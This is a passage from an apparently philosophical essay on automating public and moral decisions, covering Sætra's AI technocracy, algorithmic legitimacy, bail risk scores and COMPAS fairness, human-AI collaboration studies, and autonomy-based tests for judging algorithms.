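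Requiring a human decider can also do harm when no human is in a position to decide well. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, gives the example of a self-driving car that comes upon an accident and must brake hard or swerve before its passenger could understand the situation. Speed is one of his seven reasons for automating decisions with a moral side. Another is scale, since nobody could review each of the millions of times a website might show someone a sensitive advertisement. A third is complexity. Kidney exchanges use software to match donors with patients, and there are far too many possible sets of matches for a committee to compare. Even if the software only drew up a shortlist for the committee, it would have to make moral choices about which sets to leave out.

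Conitzer's other reasons are that a machine may better predict consequences such as a new drug's side effects, and that people can audit it and cannot bribe it. Conitzer adds that humans judge badly when they are tired, drunk or personally involved, and that machines can be cheaper. For example, a government health hotline might serve callers less well with AI than with trained staff, but save money that could pay for preventive care.

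Conitzer doesn't claim that these benefits outweigh the risks, which depend largely on whether people can review the decisions. Staff can check a sample of the advertising decisions, but nobody can stop the car from swerving the wrong way. Review would sometimes undo the benefit. If officials can overrule an incorruptible system whenever they like, someone can bribe the officials, so Conitzer suggests letting a supermajority of human judges overrule it instead. All seven reasons are derivative, since a sufficiently fast, cheap and honest human would provide the same benefits.

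### Sætra's technocracy and the magical decision box

A caseworker applies rules that others have made. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks whether a machine could make the rules as well. A *technocracy* is usually a government in which scientific and technical experts hold power. In Sætra's version, the people or their politicians choose society's goals, and AI works out the policies that will achieve them and puts them into effect. He argues for it from three premises:

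1. We should evaluate policies by the fundamental moral values of the society in question, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. We should implement the policies that are best by this test.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic issues.

Sætra concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact our policies. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this, and he assumes the third premise for the sake of argument. He calls his defence shallow because it is incomplete until it deals with the objections, and because it sets aside some problems, including bias and privacy.

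To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines that a society finds a *magical decision box* of unknown origin, which takes goals and constraints and produces decisions. Rigorous tests show that its policies achieve the goals significantly better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

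Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion claims more than they support. The third premise covers only certain areas. A parliament could also ask the box for the best policy and then vote it into law, without giving the box any power. To rule this out, Sætra would need to add that parliament would delay or spoil the box's policies so badly that it should not vote on them at all.

Sætra considers five political objections. One, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people need full political participation to be satisfied. He replies that most people already take little part in politics, and that some scholars think Aristotle ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. Another is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they do not participate in it. Sætra answers that they would still participate, on equal terms, in debates about values, which might be easier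 to follow than debates about policy. He also notes that not everyone bases legitimacy on participation, and cites Thomas Hobbes, who based it on a social contract that gives people security.

The third objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and well-being. Sætra thinks this would have absurd consequences, since it would forbid even a car's brake assist. His reply answers the objection as he words it, but few critics would put it so broadly, and someone could accept brake assist while still objecting to a computer writing the criminal law.

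The fourth objection is that AI is not transparent, so people cannot fully control it. Sætra replies that we can judge it by its results, as politicians do when they adopt a tax reform without following the economists' calculations. He adds that AI is transparent as long as nobody hides its methods or data. By that definition, AI can be transparent even if people cannot understand it. The last objection is that AI makes it less clear who is accountable. Sætra responds that the law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the machines.

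Sætra's defence holds only under certain conditions. AI needs backup and control systems because it can fail when circumstances change, as many models trained on normal behaviour did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Real systems also need close supervision because, unlike the box, they have makers, who often want to make a profit. If God had made the box, Sætra says, we should use it. Finally, humans must keep control of society's core values and direction.

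Whether this last condition concedes that some decisions must be human depends on why humans should keep this role. Sætra sometimes writes of finding or ascertaining a society's values, as if they already existed. In that case humans are useful as a source of information, and a box that could discover our values more accurately than an election might take over this task too. Elsewhere he writes of humans deciding what their fundamental values are. If a society's values are partly the ones it chooses, a box cannot supply them, however well it predicts the choice.

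On this second reading, he concedes that some decisions belong to particular deciders, but being human is not enough to make someone the right decider. A committee of Norwegians could not choose New Zealand's values for it, even if every member were wise and well informed. The choice belongs to New Zealanders because it is their society.

Confining the box to technical matters is also difficult. In the benefits office, weighing the harm of wrongful rejections against that of wrongful grants requires a value judgment. If parliament leaves that judgment open, the box has to make it, but if parliament settles every such question in advance, it is making much of the policy itself. Conitzer's kidney exchange raises the same problem because we cannot cleanly separate the moral choices from the calculation. Sætra recognises that technical issues are also political, but his division of labour works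 only if humans can state their values precisely enough for a machine to follow.

### Good government and rightful government

If a foreign army occupied a country and ran its hospitals, courts and schools better than the elected government had, most people would still deny that it had a right to govern. The occupiers and the elected ministers are all human, so the decider's identity seems to matter here for a reason that has nothing to do with machines.

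Philosophers call the right to govern *legitimacy*. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt criticise how writers on automated decisions use the term. According to a summary by the research group MINT Lab, they argue that these writers often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Sætra's second objection makes this confusion easy because it concerns what people will *regard* as legitimate, and people might accept a box that has no right to govern them or reject one that has that right.

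The best-known argument that algorithms threaten legitimacy comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). *Algocracy* is government in which algorithms make or largely determine public decisions. Danaher uses the word neutrally, and he is thinking of data-mining software in public offices rather than of computers that seize power. He distinguishes three views of legitimacy. Pure instrumentalists care only about a procedure's results, and so might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate. Pure proceduralists care only about the procedure itself, and might have to approve of a respectful one that regularly led to disaster. Danaher holds a mixed view on which both count. His argument is:

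1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. If only results confer legitimacy and some people are better at achieving them, it seems those people should rule. Estlund objects that they might be unable to justify their decisions in terms everyone else can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms make this problem worse. He compares public decisions with an Amazon warehouse in which software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software.

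A citizen who knows only that a program picks out likely tax evaders is in a similar position. Danaher argues that she must be able to examine and challenge the factors that count against her, though she need not understand every line of code. Trade secrets, machine learning and the interaction of many programs make this difficult. Having humans review the program may not help much, because the reviewers would be experts whom ordinary citizens could not check, and the result would be an epistocracy.

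The magical decision box fails Danaher's test because nobody can understand it. The benefits system may pass. If a fixed formula gives each claimant a short list of the facts that counted, she may understand its decision better than a caseworker's hunch. Understanding also depends on people's training. The philosopher Chomanski distinguishes algorithms that people cannot follow because they have not learned to read code, which education could in principle fix, from those that even specialists may be unable to understand. Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms, which may catch more tax evaders and treat minorities more fairly. He thinks we have to weigh such gains against the loss of participation and understanding.

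Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only because opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. For instance, a minister who conceals her reasons may breach a duty to account for what she has done. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that these standards apply to them with less force and that critics need new arguments.

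This reply is more convincing for a box that decides alone than for a system that an office uses, though somebody had to put even the box into operation. The benefits office has a duty to tell claimants why it refused them. It breaches that duty if it adopts a system whose reasons it cannot find out, whether or not the system has duties of its own.

Could a large majority make the box legitimate by choosing it in a referendum, if voters could switch it off at any later election? In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) warn against equating democracy with majority preference. They object, for example, to the label "Democratic AI" for a system that designs whatever economic arrangement most people prefer. They describe several richer accounts of democracy, which differ in how strongly they count against the box.

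Joseph Schumpeter thought the people's main role was to choose leaders in competitive elections and then let them govern. A box that voters could replace with a rival might come fairly close to this, although Sætra and his colleagues think that governing also requires leadership. Robert Dahl stressed the many organisations through which groups make themselves heard, which would have little to do if nobody could argue with the government. Jürgen Habermas thinks citizens must be able to persuade one another, which may change their preferences. A box that merely added up their existing preferences would leave this out. Chantal Mouffe sees politics as a contest in which some conflicts should remain unresolved, so even a perfect compromise could be a loss.

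Sætra now demands more of public participation than he did in 2020, when he hoped that projects such as WeBuildAI, in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, could meet the demand for it. The 2022 article says that letting people take part in coding would be hollow without some connection to deliberation, and that companies with the data and computing power might come to rule as an oligarchy. In a later essay, *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, Sætra adds that AI should help citizens deliberate, not do it for them. But he accepts that if democracy is valuable only as an effective way to make decisions, AI will challenge it. According to a University of Oslo summary of one of his talks, people who care about human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it.

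### Collective self-rule and autonomy

A defender of the principle of conditional agential relevance might hope that the autonomy condition covers this. Laws on tax, marriage and schooling shape a person's life, so someone with no say in those laws may seem to have less opportunity to live by their own values. If so, a box that gave citizens no say would fail the standard, and the principle would not allow it to replace parliament.

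But a vote gives each person very little control. In an electorate of five million, a single vote almost never changes the result, and those who lose have to live under laws they opposed. A box that ruled without elections could leave people much freer to choose their work, religion and partners than an intolerant majority would. Sætra quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's observation that a democracy may wield totalitarian powers while an authoritarian government may act on liberal principles. If we care only about how far each person governs their own life, the liberal box could be better than a democracy.

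Under such a box, citizens would lose their share in governing the society together as equals. We could extend the autonomy condition to include this share, but the condition would then be partly about who decides, since a law can be the citizens' own only if they or someone they have authorised made it. The principle would be true of lawmaking only because we had written the right decider into the standard. It would remain substantive for individual benefit claims, where citizens can authorise either caseworkers or a system.

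Authorisation by a general law may not be enough, though. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* discusses the demand that public decisions rest on reasons that citizens can all accept. One argument for justifying each system separately, even after a democratic legislature has debated how offices may use algorithms, is that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop. Another is that having to justify a particular system forces the office to state clearly what it is for. A law that merely permitted automated benefit decisions would still leave the office to explain the purpose of its own system.

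It seems better to keep autonomy an individual matter and apply the principle only to decisions made under rules that citizens have authorised. The benefits office could then choose between its caseworkers and the system based on well-being and autonomy, but parliament could not give the system the power to set the conditions for the benefit merely because the system would set them better.

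## Whether algorithms produce better outcomes

The figures for the benefits office assume that the system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Researchers were testing whether formulas outperform people long before anyone could buy such a system. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He scored each offender by counting how many of 21 facts, such as age, offence and criminal record, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

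In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a prediction. In *clinical* prediction an expert weighs the facts mentally, and in *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well as the experts in every study, if we correct a statistical error in one that Meehl had counted in the experts' favor.

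Grove and Meehl later gathered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including predictions of diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was about as large as that between being right 50 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that a caseworker judges better because she has met the claimant.

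*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, contains a framework that helps explain these results. A machine's prediction is a function of the recorded facts, *f*(*X*). A judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant information that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* for uninformative influences on the judge, such as tiredness. The human does better only if the benefit of *U* exceeds the damage from *ε* and from combining the facts badly, and in most of the older studies it did not.

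But these studies measured accuracy, not whether the patients or prisoners fared better. They also needed an outcome that someone could check later, such as a relapse or a failed course. Whether a disability claim is valid depends partly on how we interpret the rules, so a caseworker and a formula might give different answers without any later event proving one of them wrong.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

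After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must wait for trial in jail. The judge has to predict whether the person would commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released. This prediction can be checked only for defendants who are released, because nobody finds out what the jailed defendants would have done.

Suppose 100 defendants have similar records. A judge releases 60 of them, of whom 6 commit a crime, and jails the other 40. An algorithm that uses only the records would estimate everyone's risk at 10 per cent and might release all 100. On that estimate, releasing the other 40 would add four crimes. But the judge may have jailed them because of threats they made in the courtroom. If their real risk is 50 per cent, releasing them would add 20.

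Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose bail study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, trained a model made of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied partly on the fact that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 80 of 100 defendants and a strict one 70 of another 100. Because we know what all 80 did, we can let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest, treat them as if they had been jailed, and compare the crimes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70. This way, we don't have to guess what any jailed person would have done.

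In one of the study's simulations, using the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. These are large gains in well-being, but the simulation assumes that the algorithm's choices always take effect. The study did not measure what judges would do if given the predictions as advice.

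*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score's recommendation before deciding whether to require cash bail. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if an algorithm had replaced the judge. Both the risk score and a large language model would have done worse than the judge alone. Language models have improved greatly since then, so we should not assume that current ones would also do worse.

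The two studies may disagree partly because they concern different algorithms. Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a new one for their study, while most of the scores that courts use rely on much older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one crime prediction tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. They report that comparisons between algorithms and judges have given mixed results, and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and researchers know little about when overriding them improves decisions.

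The scores predict reoffending only moderately well. Researchers usually grade them by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. One review of six American bail tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so even the best tool ranked more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly. Simple accuracy can mislead, because if fewer than 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a tool that labels every defendant safe will be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

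### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute about a risk score concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to assess more than a million defendants. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk much more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

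Both can be right. Consider an imaginary score and two groups of 1,000 defendants who reoffend at different rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

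People with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as Northpointe's standard requires. But a person who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. ProPublica objected to this kind of inequality. No score can fully meet both standards unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

The same would be true of a judge who sorted the defendants by intuition, so it is not a reason to prefer human deciders. Equal error rates also would not necessarily help anyone. We could raise the last figure for group B to 60 per cent by giving the high-risk label to 320 more harmless people. In the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), the philosopher Sune Holm calls attention to this "levelling down" objection that a supposedly fairer algorithm can be worse for some people and better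 for nobody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. A defendant's complaint is comparative if he says that a tool treats his group worse than another, and non-comparative if he says that the tool is too inaccurate to justify jailing anybody. The non-comparative complaint has some force against COMPAS. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This result shows that a complicated algorithm does not always predict better than people, but it does not show that judges would do better than COMPAS, because the comparison group was not judges.

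### Humans and machines together

Many people propose letting a human decide with a machine's help, hoping to combine the strengths of both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by pooling the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well humans did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across tasks as different as diagnosis and spotting fake reviews, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

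Humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When the humans were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

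Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their work in *AutoAnalysis* with experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They had AI agents find and read the studies, which came to 420 papers by October 2026, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Leaving out unusual results shrank it to −0.20.

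The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the systems in it are probably weaker than those now in use. It excludes simple predictive formulas like those a benefits office might use, though the 2024 analysis covered mostly older forms of AI and reached the same result. Neither analysis measured whether people lost their skills over time, and results varied so much between experiments that a particular office cannot predict its own from the averages.

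A little arithmetic shows why a human can so easily make a good system worse. The benefits system gets 970 claims right and 30 wrong. Suppose a caseworker reviews every result, correcting a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoiling a share *s* of the right ones. The number of errors is then

> 30(1 − *c*) + 970*s*,

which is below 30 only if *s* is less than about 3 per cent of *c*. If she catches half of the errors, she can afford to spoil only about 1.5 per cent of the correct results. If she spoils 2 per cent, the total rises to 34, which is still well below the 50 that caseworkers make alone. This is the pattern of the meta-analyses. The better the system becomes, the harder it is for her to help. If it made only ten errors, she could afford to spoil just 0.5 per cent of the correct results.

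Doctors seem to have a similar difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although two readings of the same scan can easily share a mistake. A 2024 study found that AI assistance helped some radiologists and made others worse, in ways that were hard to predict. Both studies are now old and tested earlier AI systems than those in use today.

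Dividing a task between a human and an AI may work better than having both judge everything. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts in advance, too few to show much. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work had better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might be responsible. In the benefits office, a caseworker might interview a claimant to establish what they can do, and the formula might then apply the rules. Australia assesses older people for home care in roughly this way and still gets complaints about who decides, so dividing the work doesn't by itself prevent them.

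For the well-being condition, this evidence gives little support to a general preference for either the system or the caseworkers, because the choice depends on how well each performs the task. If the system is better, requiring that caseworkers have the last word will probably cause some claimants to lose their benefit. Caseworkers should decide when they are better, and the system's advice may improve their decisions further.

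### Equal accuracy and unequal outcomes

Two deciders who make the same number of errors can still harm different people. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) is an earlier analysis of preliminary data from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail score. It found suggestive evidence that the score helped women avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions, whatever their level of risk, while encouraging the judge to be stricter with men whom it rated as risky. Measuring only the judge's overall accuracy could miss such a shift.

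Even a decider that made no errors could do harm. In another abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, the legal scholar Ben Eidelson points out that merit is often unjustly distributed. If poor children go to bad schools, an employer who always identifies the best-qualified applicants will hire few people who grew up poor, while a more careless one would hire some by luck. Eidelson's main worry is that accurate selection can entrench such patterns. An excellent human recruiter would entrench them too, though one recruiter has less effect than a program that thousands of firms use.

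Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Imagine ten employers, each of whom wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 0.1. On average she gets one wrongful rejection in either case, but the distribution is completely different:

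| | Ten independent employers | Ten employers sharing one system |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no employer rejects her | About 35% | 90% |
| Chance that every employer rejects her | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Most applicants do better with the shared system because it never wrongly rejects them. But a tenth job offer is worth little compared with a first, which can change someone's life. Among a million qualified applicants, the shared system would wrongly reject 100,000 at all ten firms, while independent employers would almost certainly leave no one without an offer. Anyone who cares about well-being therefore has a strong reason to prefer independent employers, even though the two arrangements are equally accurate.

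Creel and Hellman (2022) begin their account of arbitrary decisions, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, with the claim that a single arbitrary rejection normally wrongs nobody. They call a rejection arbitrary when the selection method serves the employer's own aims badly. For example, a program might reject everyone who went to Williams College because the few Williams graduates in its training data happened to be bad employees. An applicant who complains about this is in effect telling the employer to pursue its own interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why the employer would owe her that. The claim has exceptions, such as when the employer has promised to use certain criteria. It also does not cover criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate.

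When many employers use the same method, it can shut the same people out of work altogether. Exclusion from a whole area of life, such as work or credit, does serious harm and needs a justification. An arbitrary method cannot justify it, and even a method that serves employers well may not. On this account, the main problem is systematic exclusion, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification.

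Breaking up the company that sells the system might not be enough. If its competitors train their systems on the same data, those systems may all reject the same people. Creel and Hellman give the example of medical AI in the United States, much of which was trained on data from patients in just three states. They propose that firms keep several models of similar quality and choose one at random for each decision. Suppose ten models each wrongly reject a different tenth of the qualified applicants, and each of the ten employers picks a model at random for each applicant. The chance that all ten employers reject a given qualified applicant is then one in ten billion again, even though no human makes the decisions. Choosing at random helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

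Human employers are not fully independent either. If all ten share a prejudice that makes them reject the same 5 per cent of qualified applicants, at least 5 per cent will be shut out everywhere, even if the employers' other mistakes differ. So the objection is to how organisations use a decider, and it would also apply to humans who all followed the same bad rule. Creel and Hellman consider having a human check a random sample of the results, and note that this adds a second method of classification, which need not be human.

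The objection takes a different form in the benefits office. A claimant has nowhere else to go, but she may be able to apply again. Suppose everyone whose claim is rejected does so, and a different caseworker, with the same chance of error, reviews each claim that a caseworker rejected. Of the 30 valid claims that the caseworkers wrongly rejected, only three would fail again. The system would reject the same 18 valid claims again. The caseworkers would also pay about 19 more invalid claims, for a total of 39, compared with the system's 12. They would then do less harm overall if a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful grant, whereas without repeat claims the system did less harm whatever the ratio. The office could avoid having the system repeat its own errors by sending repeat claims to a caseworker or to a different system.

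### Thoma's moral proxy problem

Moving from many deciders to one also raises the question of how much risk to take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that a machine that isn't itself morally responsible acts as a proxy for a human, and that it is often unclear which human. It might stand in for a *low-level agent*, such as a car's owner or the official the machine replaces, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator who controls many of its decisions at once. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*.

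In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved will choose it. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma thinks this cautious choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

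Now suppose a designer has to set a policy for 100 such emergencies. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, the cautious policy looks hard to defend. So the same decision may seem right to the coordinator on duty and wrong to the designer, even though they agree about the facts and value every life equally.

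According to Thoma, if machines stand in for low-level agents, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they stand in for high-level agents, companies or governments will impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ and used to decide for themselves. A standard of well-being can't settle which is better unless it specifies how to treat risk. Respect for autonomy may favour letting people choose their own settings, but a rescue centre's settings affect strangers, who may not share the coordinator's caution.

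None of this depends on the decider being a machine, since a rescue service could order its human coordinators always to take the gamble, and a designer could program a machine to be cautious. Automation does make central control much easier because, as Thoma notes, human coordinators have little time to think and we often excuse them for departing from guidelines. The objection is again to how an organization uses the decider, and it gives a reason to prefer human deciders only where their independence is worth more than the lives a common policy would save or the benefits it would bring.

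Her calculation also assumes that the 100 emergencies are independent and that the estimate of 50 per cent is correct. The latter assumption is risky with a shared system, because its estimates may be wrong in the same way for every emergency. If the true chance of success at the second accident is only 30 per cent, always going there saves 90 people on average, ten fewer than the cautious policy. Human coordinators would misjudge the chances too, but some would probably be too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

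## What respect for autonomy requires of a decider

The benefits system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers, but it meets the liberal-utilitarian standard only if it also respects claimants' autonomy. Respecting their autonomy clearly includes giving them honest reasons and a chance to appeal. We need a fuller account of this respect to explain why these things matter and whether a decider owes claimants anything else.

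Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, a chapter of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, hold that autonomy requires competence, authenticity and supportive social conditions. For example, a disabled woman who wants to live in her own flat is competent if she can understand her situation and reason about it. Her wish is authentic if it reflects her own values and not, say, her relatives' insistence that she is a burden. She also needs social conditions that let her act on it, such as an income and landlords who will rent to her. A benefits decision mostly affects these social conditions, while a misleading letter would interfere with her understanding.

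Rubel and his colleagues give two arguments for respecting autonomy. The first, from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, is that each of us treats our own capacity to decide what matters as a source of value, so we can't consistently deny its value in other people. The second, which a utilitarian like Mill could accept, is that autonomy is part of well-being. They derive the *reasonable endorsement test* from these and related ideas. Under this test, we may do something to people only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it.

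A person can reasonably endorse a principle because it fits her own values or because it sets fair terms for living with others. A claimant who narrowly fails to qualify would rather have the money, but she can still endorse a rule that excludes her if it draws the line sensibly and applies to everyone.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, agree that today's AI systems can't literally respect anybody, but argue that these systems still ought not to obstruct people's autonomy. They mean "ought" in the sense that a clock ought to show the right time, even though it has no duties. The duties belong to the people who design, sell and use the systems. We can therefore ask what a moral agent in the decider's place would have to do for the claimant, and require the office to make sure its system does the same. Someone may still insist that respect includes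 an attitude only a person can have, but that is an argument about dignity, not about how far the claimant controls her own life.

### Teachers scored by an algorithm

In 2007 Washington, DC, set out to improve its public schools with IMPACT, an algorithm for identifying ineffective teachers. The district fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a *value-added model*, which estimates how much one teacher contributed to pupils' results in annual tests.

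The American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores. In the city's poorest ward, 88 per cent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest. Hunger, illness and a noisy home all lower test results, and a model that uses only the results can't reliably distinguish their effects from bad teaching. Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well when evaluators watched her lessons that they asked to film her as an example to others. That same year, her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.

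It is harder to say what was morally wrong. Losing a job harms a teacher, but a school may justifiably fire someone who teaches badly. IMPACT was not obviously unfair either, since its errors might have been spread evenly among teachers. Rubel and his colleagues conclude that the district wronged the teachers by judging them with a system they could not reasonably endorse. They give four considerations that determine whether people can reasonably endorse such a system.

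The first consideration is reliability, because teachers can accept being judged on how well they teach, but not by a measure that often gets this wrong. They can also object if a score depends on things they aren't responsible for. If children learn less because their classroom has no air conditioning, the heat will lower their teacher's score even if the score measures learning perfectly. The stakes matter too, because a teacher might welcome the same unreliable score as private feedback. Finally, some teachers may bear a heavier burden than others. IMPACT probably did more harm to teachers in poor schools, where a larger share of the teachers came from minorities.

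All four complaints would apply to a head teacher who fired people based on their pupils' raw test results, so none of them depends on the decider being a machine. Supporters of IMPACT also reasonably worried that, if humans decided, a teacher might keep her job by being friendly with the administrators.

The responsibility requirement can't apply to every decision. Nobody is responsible for having epilepsy, and a disability benefit exists to help people with such conditions. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, similarly note that teachers could endorse a system in which their jobs depended on population decline. The requirement is most plausible where a decision grades or punishes people for what they have done. For the benefits office, the relevant considerations are reliability, stakes and relative burden. The stakes are high, and the system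 is more reliable than the caseworkers, but claimants whose symptoms come and go could still object if it were much less reliable for them than for everyone else.

### Does the test need autonomy?

Hill's *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy* offers a counterexample to the view that an act is permissible only if everyone could reasonably endorse a principle permitting it. After a nuclear war, an AI takes good care of the few survivors but will torture and destroy them all if they ever reach a consensus on any moral principle. It would surely be permissible for one survivor to hug another. Yet the survivors could not all reasonably endorse a principle permitting hugs, because they would die if they did.

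A defender might reply that the threat gives the survivors a reason not to agree with one another, but no reason to think the principle is flawed. If only objections to the principle itself count, the test still works. The defender then has to say which objections are to the principle itself, and much of the moral argument will be about that.

Hill doesn't think the counterexample matters much in practice. Astronomers can use general relativity to predict the movements of planets even though it fails for very small objects, and the endorsement test may likewise work for algorithms. His more damaging claim is that the four considerations are enough to reach the verdict without mentioning autonomy. A consequentialist can condemn unreliable teacher scores because they lead to bad results, and a virtue ethicist can condemn them because using them neither shows nor cultivates virtue. Hill suggests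 that we instead condemn the use of an algorithm when every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is wrong.

If Hill is right about all such cases, the autonomy condition adds little to the well-being condition. He may well be right about the teachers, but his argument is harder to extend to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after reading a report that included Loomis's COMPAS risk scores. Rubel and his colleagues accept that Loomis may have received the same sentence without the scores. Loomis is white, so the racial disparity in the tool's errors probably didn't hurt him either. They still think the court wronged him, because he could not understand how the tool had assessed him or use that understanding to argue his case. A consequentialist could point to his distress, or to the effect of such secrecy on other defendants. But if we think Loomis himself had a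 complaint even though his sentence was unaffected, we need something like autonomy to explain it.

### Reasons that the subject can use

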